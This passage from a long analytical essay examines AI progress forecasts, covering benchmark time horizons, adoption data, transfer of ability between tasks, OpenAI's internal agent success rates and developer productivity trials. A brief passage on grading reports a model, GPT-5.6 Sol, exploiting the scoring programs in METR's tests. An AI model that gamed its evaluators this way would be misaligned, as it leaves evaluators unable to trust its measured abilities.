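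In October OpenAI published over 700 proofs written by an unreleased model (TNW, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). The proofs solved many of the problems in Epoch's set at once, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. That total includes any that people solved without AI, but it is still far above the two that Astra solved under the benchmark's rules. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the difference comes from a better model and how much from more spending because, as Epoch noted in September, AI companies have disclosed little about how they get their best mathematical results.

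A company can also release a model with some of its functions restricted. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its full cybersecurity abilities. A safety evaluator has good reason to count what the model can do without the restrictions, since someone might steal the model or find a way around them. But the capability that customers can buy is the relevant one for forecasting how much security work AI will do next year.

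### Adoption

In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* covered US Census Bureau figures showing that the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow more than fourfold over the same period. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a share of firms can't exceed 100%, but they show how much measured progress differs between the two ends of Narayanan's table.

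Large companies are adopting AI faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that firms need time to reorganise before a technology pays off. It is weak evidence, though, because "any effect" counts small and large gains alike, so the same 37% could be earning much more from AI than before.

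The Census figure has a similar problem, since a firm with one occasional user may count the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating access as adoption, and want to know how many people use a given capability, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors used AI, but the uses it counted included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

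Narayanan's slides include an older estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The gain is a quarter of the share of hours at both ends of the range, which implies that people get about 25% more done while using AI. At that rate, quadrupling the hours would quadruple the overall gain even if the models never improved.

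### Capability overhang

Forecasters use the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what a model could do and what people use it for. Part of this gap exists because nobody has yet found the best way to run the model. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve AI systems after their initial training in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The methods included better prompts, access to tools, and generating several answers and choosing the best. Most of them raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have.

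A fivefold increase in compute is worth about half a year of progress at the frontier, and a twentyfold increase about eleven months, according to Ho and colleagues' estimate of the returns to compute. These figures are only a rough guide to general capability, because Davidson and colleagues measured each method on tasks that suited it. Their results also come from models now several generations old, but Sol's tripled score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that better elicitation can still make a large difference.

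The rest of the overhang exists because people don't use what is already available. A change in the product can suddenly increase use. Few users had been choosing reasoning models by hand, but GPT-5 switches to one automatically when a question seems to need it, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this dramatically increased the use of such models.

A large overhang can support opposite forecasts. The economic effects of AI could keep growing for years after models stopped improving, and some could arrive quickly once developers remove an obstacle. But a large overhang may also be a sign that the obstacles are hard to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that earlier technology has already sped up much of the work that AI does well, and that regulation and other outside constraints often protect the real bottlenecks. A better menu in ChatGPT removes an obstacle that developers control, but it doesn't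 help modernize air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the cost.

### When the developer is the user

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI company can use a model for its own research immediately, without waiting for a release or accepting the restrictions on the public version. Its engineers can build a harness around the model and spend far more than $300 on a problem, and they don't need to persuade a regulator or retrain a workforce. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their own measurements of how much AI research their models do. If this work speeds up the development of the next model, slow adoption in law firms and hospitals need not delay progress in AI. Kokotajlo's group, which expects AI to start improving itself in a loop, can therefore accept that most firms adopt technology slowly and still predict rapid change.

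Unreliable agents are easier to tolerate in research when a computer can check their results. A laboratory can discard ninety-nine failed attempts to speed up a program and keep the one that works. Unreliability is a bigger problem for decisions that are hard to check, such as which line of research should get a month of computing.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some bottlenecks to both building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* gives the examples of self-driving cars and agents that book travel, which developers have to test in the real world to discover how they fail. Collecting that data takes time, and people may be reluctant to use systems that are still being tested. On this view, slow adoption also slows the technology, because AI has to learn from real-world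 use.

This answer is convincing for driving but much less so for mathematics and programming, where a company can set its own problems and have a computer check the answers. Much of AI research is programming, so the reply gives good reason to think that models could keep improving quickly at research-related work while adoption stays slow. It doesn't establish that those models would then transform the economy quickly, since they would still face the obstacles in hospitals, courts and factories. Narayanan and Kapoor concede, in a footnote to their 2025 guide, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

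Narayanan and Kapoor make a further exception for misuse. An attacker can cause harm without first taking an organisation through a slow process of adoption. A forecast of AI-assisted cyberattacks therefore can't assume the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor allow for economic change, and depends much more on who can get hold of an unrestricted model and how well defenders prepare.

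## Does ability on one kind of task carry over to others?

AI research involves choosing questions and judging half-finished ideas as well as programming. Witkin notes in his critique that the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. That extrapolation works only if models that get better at software also get better at other kinds of work, or if developers separately improve the models' other abilities at about the same pace.

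Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these two possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does not improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities.

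In the history of AI, ability on one kind of task has sometimes carried over to others and sometimes not. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Later, language models trained to predict the next word of largely unsorted web text beat specialised programs on many language tasks.

In the deep world, progress in software is evidence about law and medicine too, including tasks that no developer has trained a model to do. It is evidence only about work that developers can train for and are willing to pay for if the contingent world is the real one. Epoch expects broad improvement to continue even in that case, but only while growth and investment keep funding it. It quotes Steve Newman, a software engineer and writer, asking how far developers can get by putting "an insane number of things" into the training data.

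### Why both worlds produce one dominant factor

Most of the statistical evidence comes from factor analysis or the related method of principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. This sum is the first component, and its share of the total variation measures how close the scores are to being one-dimensional. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

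A contingent world can also produce a large first component, so finding one does not establish the deep world. In a hypothetical example, 12 unrelated skills each have their own benchmark, and a set of models is released evenly over four years. Developers raise every skill by 10 points a year, and each score also departs from its trend by an independent random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The scores are correlated across models only because every skill improves over time.

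The trend gives each benchmark a variance of 40²/12, or about 133, and the random part adds 25. The correlation between any two benchmarks is therefore 133/158, or 0.84. If all *K* benchmarks have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.84, the share is about 86%. If all the models had come out within six months, the correlation would be only 0.08 and the share 15%. The skills are equally unrelated in both cases, but an analyst who saw the 86% figure might well conclude that one ability explained nearly everything.

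Money can have the same effect as time. A company with a larger budget can buy more computing and more training data of every kind, so its models may lead on every benchmark without one skill helping another. Test designers also add to the pattern. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. Scores on benchmarks built this way will tend to rise in the same few years, even if the abilities they test are unrelated.

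### One large component and a trace of Claude

Epoch analysed the data behind its index, keeping benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first principal component explained about half of the variation in scores. Its largest weights were all positive and similar in size, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4.

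Ho and colleagues' figure of 86% for a single capability number is higher partly because it reflects their equation's success in predicting that some benchmarks are harder than others. Principal component analysis ignores these differences in difficulty. The two analyses also used different sets of benchmarks and handled missing scores differently.

To decide how many components were real, Epoch compared them with components from random data of the same shape, a check called parallel analysis. The second component was borderline by this test. Its weights were positive for benchmarks on which the model acts as an agent, such as using a computer or doing office work in a simulated company, and negative for two visual benchmarks and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

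Epoch takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. But Epoch accepts that the component is too close to noise to support much. The pattern had also changed by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath Tier 4. We can't tell from the scores whether that improvement came from training in mathematics or from Anthropic's work on coding.

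### When two tests of the same scores disagree

*One Capability or Many?* reports a much larger first component than Epoch's, accounting for 79.4% of the variation in scores on twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every model with the same harness, which removes one source of noise. The choice of benchmarks may also explain part of the difference. The study excluded the leaderboard's only benchmark with images because too few models had a score on it, so it would miss a separate visual ability. Epoch's second component was partly a contrast between visual tests and agent tests.

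Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work. They include GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The study ran two tests of whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that the other eight miss. Its hypotheses and thresholds were fixed before the analysis.

In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, both before and after the study removed the effect of release date. When the study extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks grouped together, but the factors were so strongly correlated that the grouping looked like a refinement of one main dimension.

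The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation. Three factors accounted for 81%, and the reduction in squared error was larger than chance would readily explain (0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055). The result depended on the prediction method. With methods based on decision trees, the simple average predicted better than the three factors, though these methods made larger errors overall.

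The two tests can disagree because a pattern too small to count as a factor can still improve predictions. To count, a factor has to account for more shared variation than random data would produce, which is difficult with few models. Using three factors instead of one also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so what the single number misses is not specific to paid work.

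Neither test shows how far exam ability carries over to these work-like tasks. When the study predicted GDPval, for example, the predictors still included the other three economic benchmarks. A stricter test would predict all four from the academic benchmarks alone.

### Removing the calendar

Removing the effect of release date would eliminate the correlations in the imaginary example, but with real scores it only weakens them. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On the five benchmarks he used most, 19 models had complete scores, and the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. After he subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, it still accounted for 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

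*One Capability or Many?* made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop. This main analysis treated each setting of a model's reasoning effort as a separate entry. When the study used one entry per model instead, the first factor's share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points.

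These results make it unlikely that release date alone explains why scores rise together. Differences in size and budget could still contribute, since they exist even among models released on the same day. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* removed the estimated effect of model size instead, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation could still reflect better data or more skilled engineers, which can't be determined from the published scores.

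Adjusting for date can also remove too much. If a single underlying ability has been rising for years, subtracting the time trend removes most of its growth. We would therefore expect a weaker first factor after the adjustment whether or not such an ability exists.

### Is the general factor fading?

Krakauer also grouped the models by release date. With the five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released over the next six months. With four benchmarks, he could cover two more periods.

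| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the decline as specialisation. In the second period, companies mostly scaled up the same recipe, so every ability improved together. Reasoning models and tools then began to make some abilities improve faster than others. He calls his conclusions provisional because the sample is small, and the last figure comes from only four models.

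There are more mundane explanations for at least part of the decline. The third period was half as long as the second, so scores had less time to rise together. Average scores on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80% between those periods, and noise accounts for more of the differences between models as benchmarks saturate. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, the first component never explained less than 90% of the variance on the four benchmarks.

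He finds further evidence of specialisation in the scores that remain after removing the first component. Seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24, but the arithmetic accounts for almost all of that average. The first component gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so after its removal each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above expectation on one benchmark must therefore be below expectation on others. For five benchmarks with similar amounts of remaining variation, this alone produces an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

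Scores on competition mathematics were still positively correlated with scores on hard science questions (0.59), as were scores on school arithmetic with scores on short programming problems (0.53). But when Krakauer repeated the analysis within each period, the correlation between mathematics and science fell from 0.92 to 0.13, so this grouping may not be stable either.

### General ability plus something local

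*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many of these models are modified or compressed copies of a few base models and share their strengths and weaknesses, so the sample contains much less information than 4,000 independently built models would. A model's contributor explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than its architecture did.

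Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the six benchmarks on the leaderboard. They preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. On held-back answers, this structure ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the general factor alone. A structure with six unrelated factors did as well as the preferred one on the held-back answers but fitted the correlations between questions worse. A more flexible structure fitted the correlations slightly better but scored only 77% on the held-back answers, which suggests that it had fitted noise.

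This fits a middle case between Epoch's two extremes, in which models share a general ability but part of their success on each benchmark is specific to that benchmark. That part might be a real skill or just familiarity with the question format.

Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor rose reliably with model size, but gains from scaling on one benchmark could come with losses on another. Training after the initial stage could also move benchmark scores in opposite directions. These results are hard to reconcile with a purely deep world, where developers could only raise one ability and no benchmark should get worse when another improves. The leaderboard's models are older than today's, but these trade-offs are closer to direct evidence about transfer than the number of factors is.

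### Why training favours tasks a computer can check

Nearly all of this evidence comes from clean, easily verified problems, the kind Understanding AI points out most AI benchmarks use. Scores on these problems could correlate perfectly and still be weak evidence of how well a model does work that needs judgement.

The difference between checkable work and judgement matters because of how developers now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and receives a reward for each success, and training then makes similar attempts more likely. A computer can run the tests for a programming problem in seconds and repeat the process millions of times. But the merits of a new research direction may take months to become clear, and a good idea can fail through bad luck.

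Developers can ask people or another model to grade such work, but a model learns less from unreliable grades. Suppose a grader approves 60% of good research ideas and 50% of bad ones. A perfect grader could show which to reward from one good idea and one bad one, but this grader must judge about 200 of each before the difference in approval rates is twice its standard error. A model may also learn to produce what the grader approves, whether or not it is good, much as GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the scoring programs in METR's tests.

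If the link between abilities is deep, this limitation would matter less, because practice on checkable problems would also improve judgement. If the link is contingent, the gap between skill on checkable problems and judgement would keep growing until developers found a way to train judgement directly.

### METR's tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

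The models are nonetheless improving at the design task. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both this rating and the finding that no design was useful can be correct if the bar is lower than the standard METR's researchers would apply to their own work. Most professional programmers would probably also fail to meet that standard.

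Models are worse at these tasks than at coding, but that alone doesn't show which of the two worlds we are in. Even in a deep world, designing a good evaluation could be harder than the software tasks that models now complete, so models would learn to do it later. Comparing growth rates would be more useful, because if a single ability underlies both, judgement should improve along with software skills. Two verbal ratings a year apart are consistent with that, but they don't provide a rate, and developers may also have started to train for this kind of work. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

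The ADeLe results, however, contain a hint of transfer. Reasoning models get much of their extra training on problems with checkable answers, yet they were also better at modelling other minds. We wouldn't expect this if training on one kind of task improved only that kind. The evidence is thin, though, and the models differed in other ways too.

### Experiments that could separate the two worlds

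Epoch proposes testing models on an unusual skill, using a benchmark that has not leaked into their training data. If general capability is deep, models with more of it should do better on the benchmark even though no developer prepared them for it, whereas if it is contingent, it should predict scores poorly.

Outsiders can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model, because they can't inspect what it saw in training. A puzzle that looks strange to people may resemble thousands of exercises that a company bought or generated. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, a collection of famous "unusual" tests would exaggerate how often general ability fails to carry over.

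A controlled training experiment would avoid much of this uncertainty. A developer could take several copies of one model, train one of them only on checkable programming problems, and keep another as a control. It would then measure both copies on programming and on distant tasks, such as judging legal arguments. On a common scale, the amount of transfer is

*T* = (extra gain on the distant tasks) / (extra gain on programming)

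where "extra" means compared with the control. If *T* is close to 1, the skills rise together as they would in the deep world. If it is close to 0, each needs its own training. A negative value would mean that practice on one made the model worse at the other.

The control model also needs training, because practice of almost any kind may teach a model to follow instructions more closely or reason for longer, which could raise its scores on all tasks. If the control had the same amount of practice on a third kind of task, these improvements would largely cancel out, leaving the effect of programming practice.

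We have no reason to expect *T* to be the same for every pair of domains. Training in programming might help a lot with mathematics but hardly at all with reading a cluttered screen, where METR's horizons are far shorter. The experiment would therefore produce a table of values, which a forecaster could use more directly than a choice between the two worlds. Suppose training in software adds 10 points on a software scale and 4 on a comparable legal scale. If this kind of training then raised the software score by 14 points a year, the legal score would rise by 5.6 points a year without any legal training, and any faster progress in law would need another source.

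## Do test results predict results in real work?

Even within software, skill on clean, automatically scored tasks may not carry over to the jobs those tasks are modeled on. OpenAI and Google have recently published success rates for work their own staff gave to AI agents, so forecasters can directly compare test results with results in real work.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how people in its research organisation, including scientists and staff who build infrastructure or manage projects, use coding agents. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether tasks succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group still involved at least one human intervention.

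OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, gives estimated success rates for tasks that agents complete on their own.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task at which they succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. METR's original trend was one doubling every seven months. On this evidence, progress in OpenAI's own work has been at least that fast.

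The classifier may count some failures as successes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people have to correct. OpenAI's September analysis also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Agents may well do worse on those tasks, since a result is often hard to judge when nobody has specified what a good one would be. If so, the rates in that analysis are too high.

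Success also depends heavily on the type of work. The next table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar and the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*).

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
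| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Communication and analysis are broad groups, so some rows may overlap. Part of the spread may also come from differences in task length, if writing serving code usually takes longer than checking on a training run.

Still, agents don't always do best where a computer can check the answer. Inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users, is at the bottom of the table, although a computer can test whether it works and how fast it is. Such code has to fit into a large existing system, unlike the code in a self-contained programming test. A forecaster who knew only that agents were excellent at programming tests would probably have put inference code near the top.

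### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to object to benchmark-based horizons. He puts the 80% time horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, which published a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. Horizons converted from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated horizons by a factor of more than 100.

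We can recover the benchmark-based horizons by multiplying each company's figure by its ratio.

| Company | 80% horizon in its own work | Naam's ratio | Implied benchmark-based horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 | 8.8 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 | 6.2 hours |

The two ratios start from different benchmark horizons, so they can't be used to compare the companies. If Naam had used 8.8 hours for both, Google's ratio would be 59. He probably calculated each horizon from a separate index score for that company's model. At five index points per doubling, a difference of 2.6 points would be enough to explain the two horizons. METR didn't measure either horizon, so an error in the conversion would change the ratios even if the workplace data were perfect.

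The size of the gap also depends on the required success rate. We can see this by fitting METR's S-shaped curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale). October's success rates of 46% and 35% correspond to log-odds of −0.16 and −0.62, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by about 0.46, compared with 0.69 in March.

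| Horizon in OpenAI's work | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These are rough estimates from two points in each month, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks in either group. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is a coincidence, because his figure includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. But the calculation shows how two claims that seem to conflict can both be right. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasters expected. At a 50% success rate, progress in the same work is close to the pace of METR's tests.

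The gap between benchmark and real-work horizons is also smaller at a 50% success rate than at 80%. METR's 50% horizons have typically been about five times its 80% horizons, so a benchmark-based 80% horizon of 8.8 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 44 hours. That is 20 times the 2.2 hours estimated here for OpenAI's own work, compared with 33 times at 80%.

### Whose time, and whose fault?

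Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in how fast people work. METR times competent newcomers, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to experts in its own systems, a tenfold correction cuts Naam's ratios from 33 to 3.3 and from 41 to 4.1. At 50% success, the same correction leaves a ratio of only about two.

A corrected ratio of 3.3 is equivalent to 1.7 doublings, or about six months if horizons double every 3.6 months. The uncorrected ratio of 33 is equivalent to 18 months. But the correction may not apply in full, because OpenAI defines difficulty by how long "a human" would take, which could mean the researcher who made the request or a skilled outsider. If it means an outsider, OpenAI's times are already similar to METR's and most of the gap remains.

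Agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with their ability. A researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool may break. Naam raised OpenAI's horizon to allow for such cases, and says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But these cases have a large effect on horizons measured at high success thresholds. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent that succeeds on 80% of the possible requests will succeed on 72% of all requests. On the rough October curve, allowing for this doubles the 80% horizon from 16 to 32 minutes, but lengthens the 50% horizon only from 2.2 to 3 hours.

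Whether to make this allowance depends on what is being forecast. An estimate of the model's ability should exclude impossible requests, since no person could have fulfilled them either, but not ambiguous ones, because a good employee would ask what the sender meant. An employer deciding how much work to hand over has reason to count those failures, along with any caused by unreliable tools.

Staff may also change what they ask agents to do as the agents improve. iXBT reports that OpenAI gives this warning about its own success rates. Grouping tasks by length corrects for a shift towards longer tasks, but not towards harder tasks of the same length. Here is a hypothetical length group in which agents improve by 20 percentage points on both easy and hard tasks.

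| | Share of easy tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| October | 40% | 80% | 30% | 50% |

The overall rate stays at 50% because staff now hand over more of the hard tasks. This could explain part of the slow growth that Naam describes.

A changing mix of tasks can also make progress look faster than it is. In OpenAI's September data, the use of coding agents for monitoring and technical help grew notably between January and August. Agents have their highest success rates on these two types of work, so if these types became a larger share of all tasks, the average success rate would have risen even without better models. To tell whether the task mix or better models contributed more, a forecaster would need monthly success rates for each type of task.

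### Research with no answer key

All these success rates are for tasks that someone has already separated from a larger project. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested whether agents could do more of the project themselves. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. It then gave agents these questions, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, and six days to produce a paper. The agents couldn't have found the answers online or in their training data, because the original papers weren't public.

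The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. They found some of the proposed research directions impressive, but the agents quickly dropped these after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Within a day the agents had given up their most ambitious aims, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. The agents' own automated reviews identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

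Both runs ended with over half the budget for model use unspent, so more time or money wouldn't obviously have helped. The agents had instructions to use the budget and could see how much was left. A programming test that rewards a correct final answer would reveal little about this kind of failure.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers they were judging. They may also have favoured their own approach to a question they had spent months on. But the result fits what OpenAI's researchers report. According to iXBT, researchers who work on safety or on later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who work on initial training said they had developed some ideas with agents, and one said an agent had suggested important ones.

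Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of it with people still involved. Agents can have high success on separate tasks without speeding up the whole process much. If they write code faster but people still have to decide which experiments are worth running, those decisions take up a growing share of the time.

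### Tests built to resemble paid work

People who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, according to polling cited in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). Test designers have tried to get closer to complete jobs with two prominent benchmarks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but the results are very different.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the GDPval benchmark in 2025. They had experienced professionals from 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or producing an engineering design. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the model's work or consider the two equally good.

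The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues published the same autumn, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. The work includes animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. A project counts as automated only if the whole delivery passes.

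| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | professionals' own work | completed freelance projects |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| Standard | as good as or better than an expert's work | acceptable to the client as a whole |
| Best score at launch, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Models released after GDPval's launch scored much higher on it. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The launch scores in the table are still the fairest comparison, because both come from systems available in the same few months.

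A model can therefore match professionals on nearly half of one set of paid tasks while hardly any of its work is acceptable on another. The freelance projects are longer, and many require video, sound or three-dimensional models, which AI systems handled badly at the time. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Scoring each freelance project as a whole can also lower the result. If a project has five independent parts and a system has a 47.6% chance of doing each one acceptably, the chance that all five are acceptable is 0.476⁵, or 2.4%. Real projects don't divide up so neatly, but a system can score low on whole projects without being poor at every part.

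Neither test lets a model discuss the job with the client over several weeks or deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes. Epoch's favourite example of a more realistic test is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. A case like this includes most of what the benchmarks leave out, but it is hard to repeat under the same conditions, so Epoch expects that such tests may take the form of repeated case studies.

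Even in programming, work that passes a test may not be acceptable in practice. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written code that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a score on such tests shouldn't be read as the share of tasks completed to an acceptable standard.

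### Do developers work faster?

An agent can also be useful without finishing a task by itself if it helps its user work faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested this in a randomized trial in early 2025. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed real issues to work on in open-source software they already knew well. The 246 tasks took about two hours each on average, and the researchers randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI tools on each one.

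The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected to take 24% less time, and even afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which already scored well on programming benchmarks. The slowdown was probably partly because the developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they had knowledge of the code that the models lacked and little to gain from help with the basics.

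METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). For developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect on task time.

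The second trial also became harder to run as the tools improved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. AI would probably have helped most on these tasks, so METR thinks the estimates understate the true gain.

OpenAI's November survey asked people what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer among 101 members of its research organisation was 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. That is a lot to give up, and these people use far better agents than METR's first participants had. But participants in METR's first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect, which is a reason not to convert such answers into a productivity gain. Spending has a similar limitation.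 The median researcher's daily use reached $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% in a month. This shows strong demand, but OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models.

Faster coding may also have a limited effect on a company's final output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

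A simple model shows how the two figures could fit together. If coding makes up a share *s* of the work behind a release and AI speeds up only that part by a factor of 2.8, total output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when *s* is about 0.36, so the results are what we would expect if coding were a little over a third of the work and testing, review and planning took as long as before. The 180% figure is the upper end of the estimates, and activity is an imperfect measure of speed because an agent may write more code than the job needs. Under the same assumptions, even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only 56% unless the rest of the work also sped up.

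### Which inferences have held

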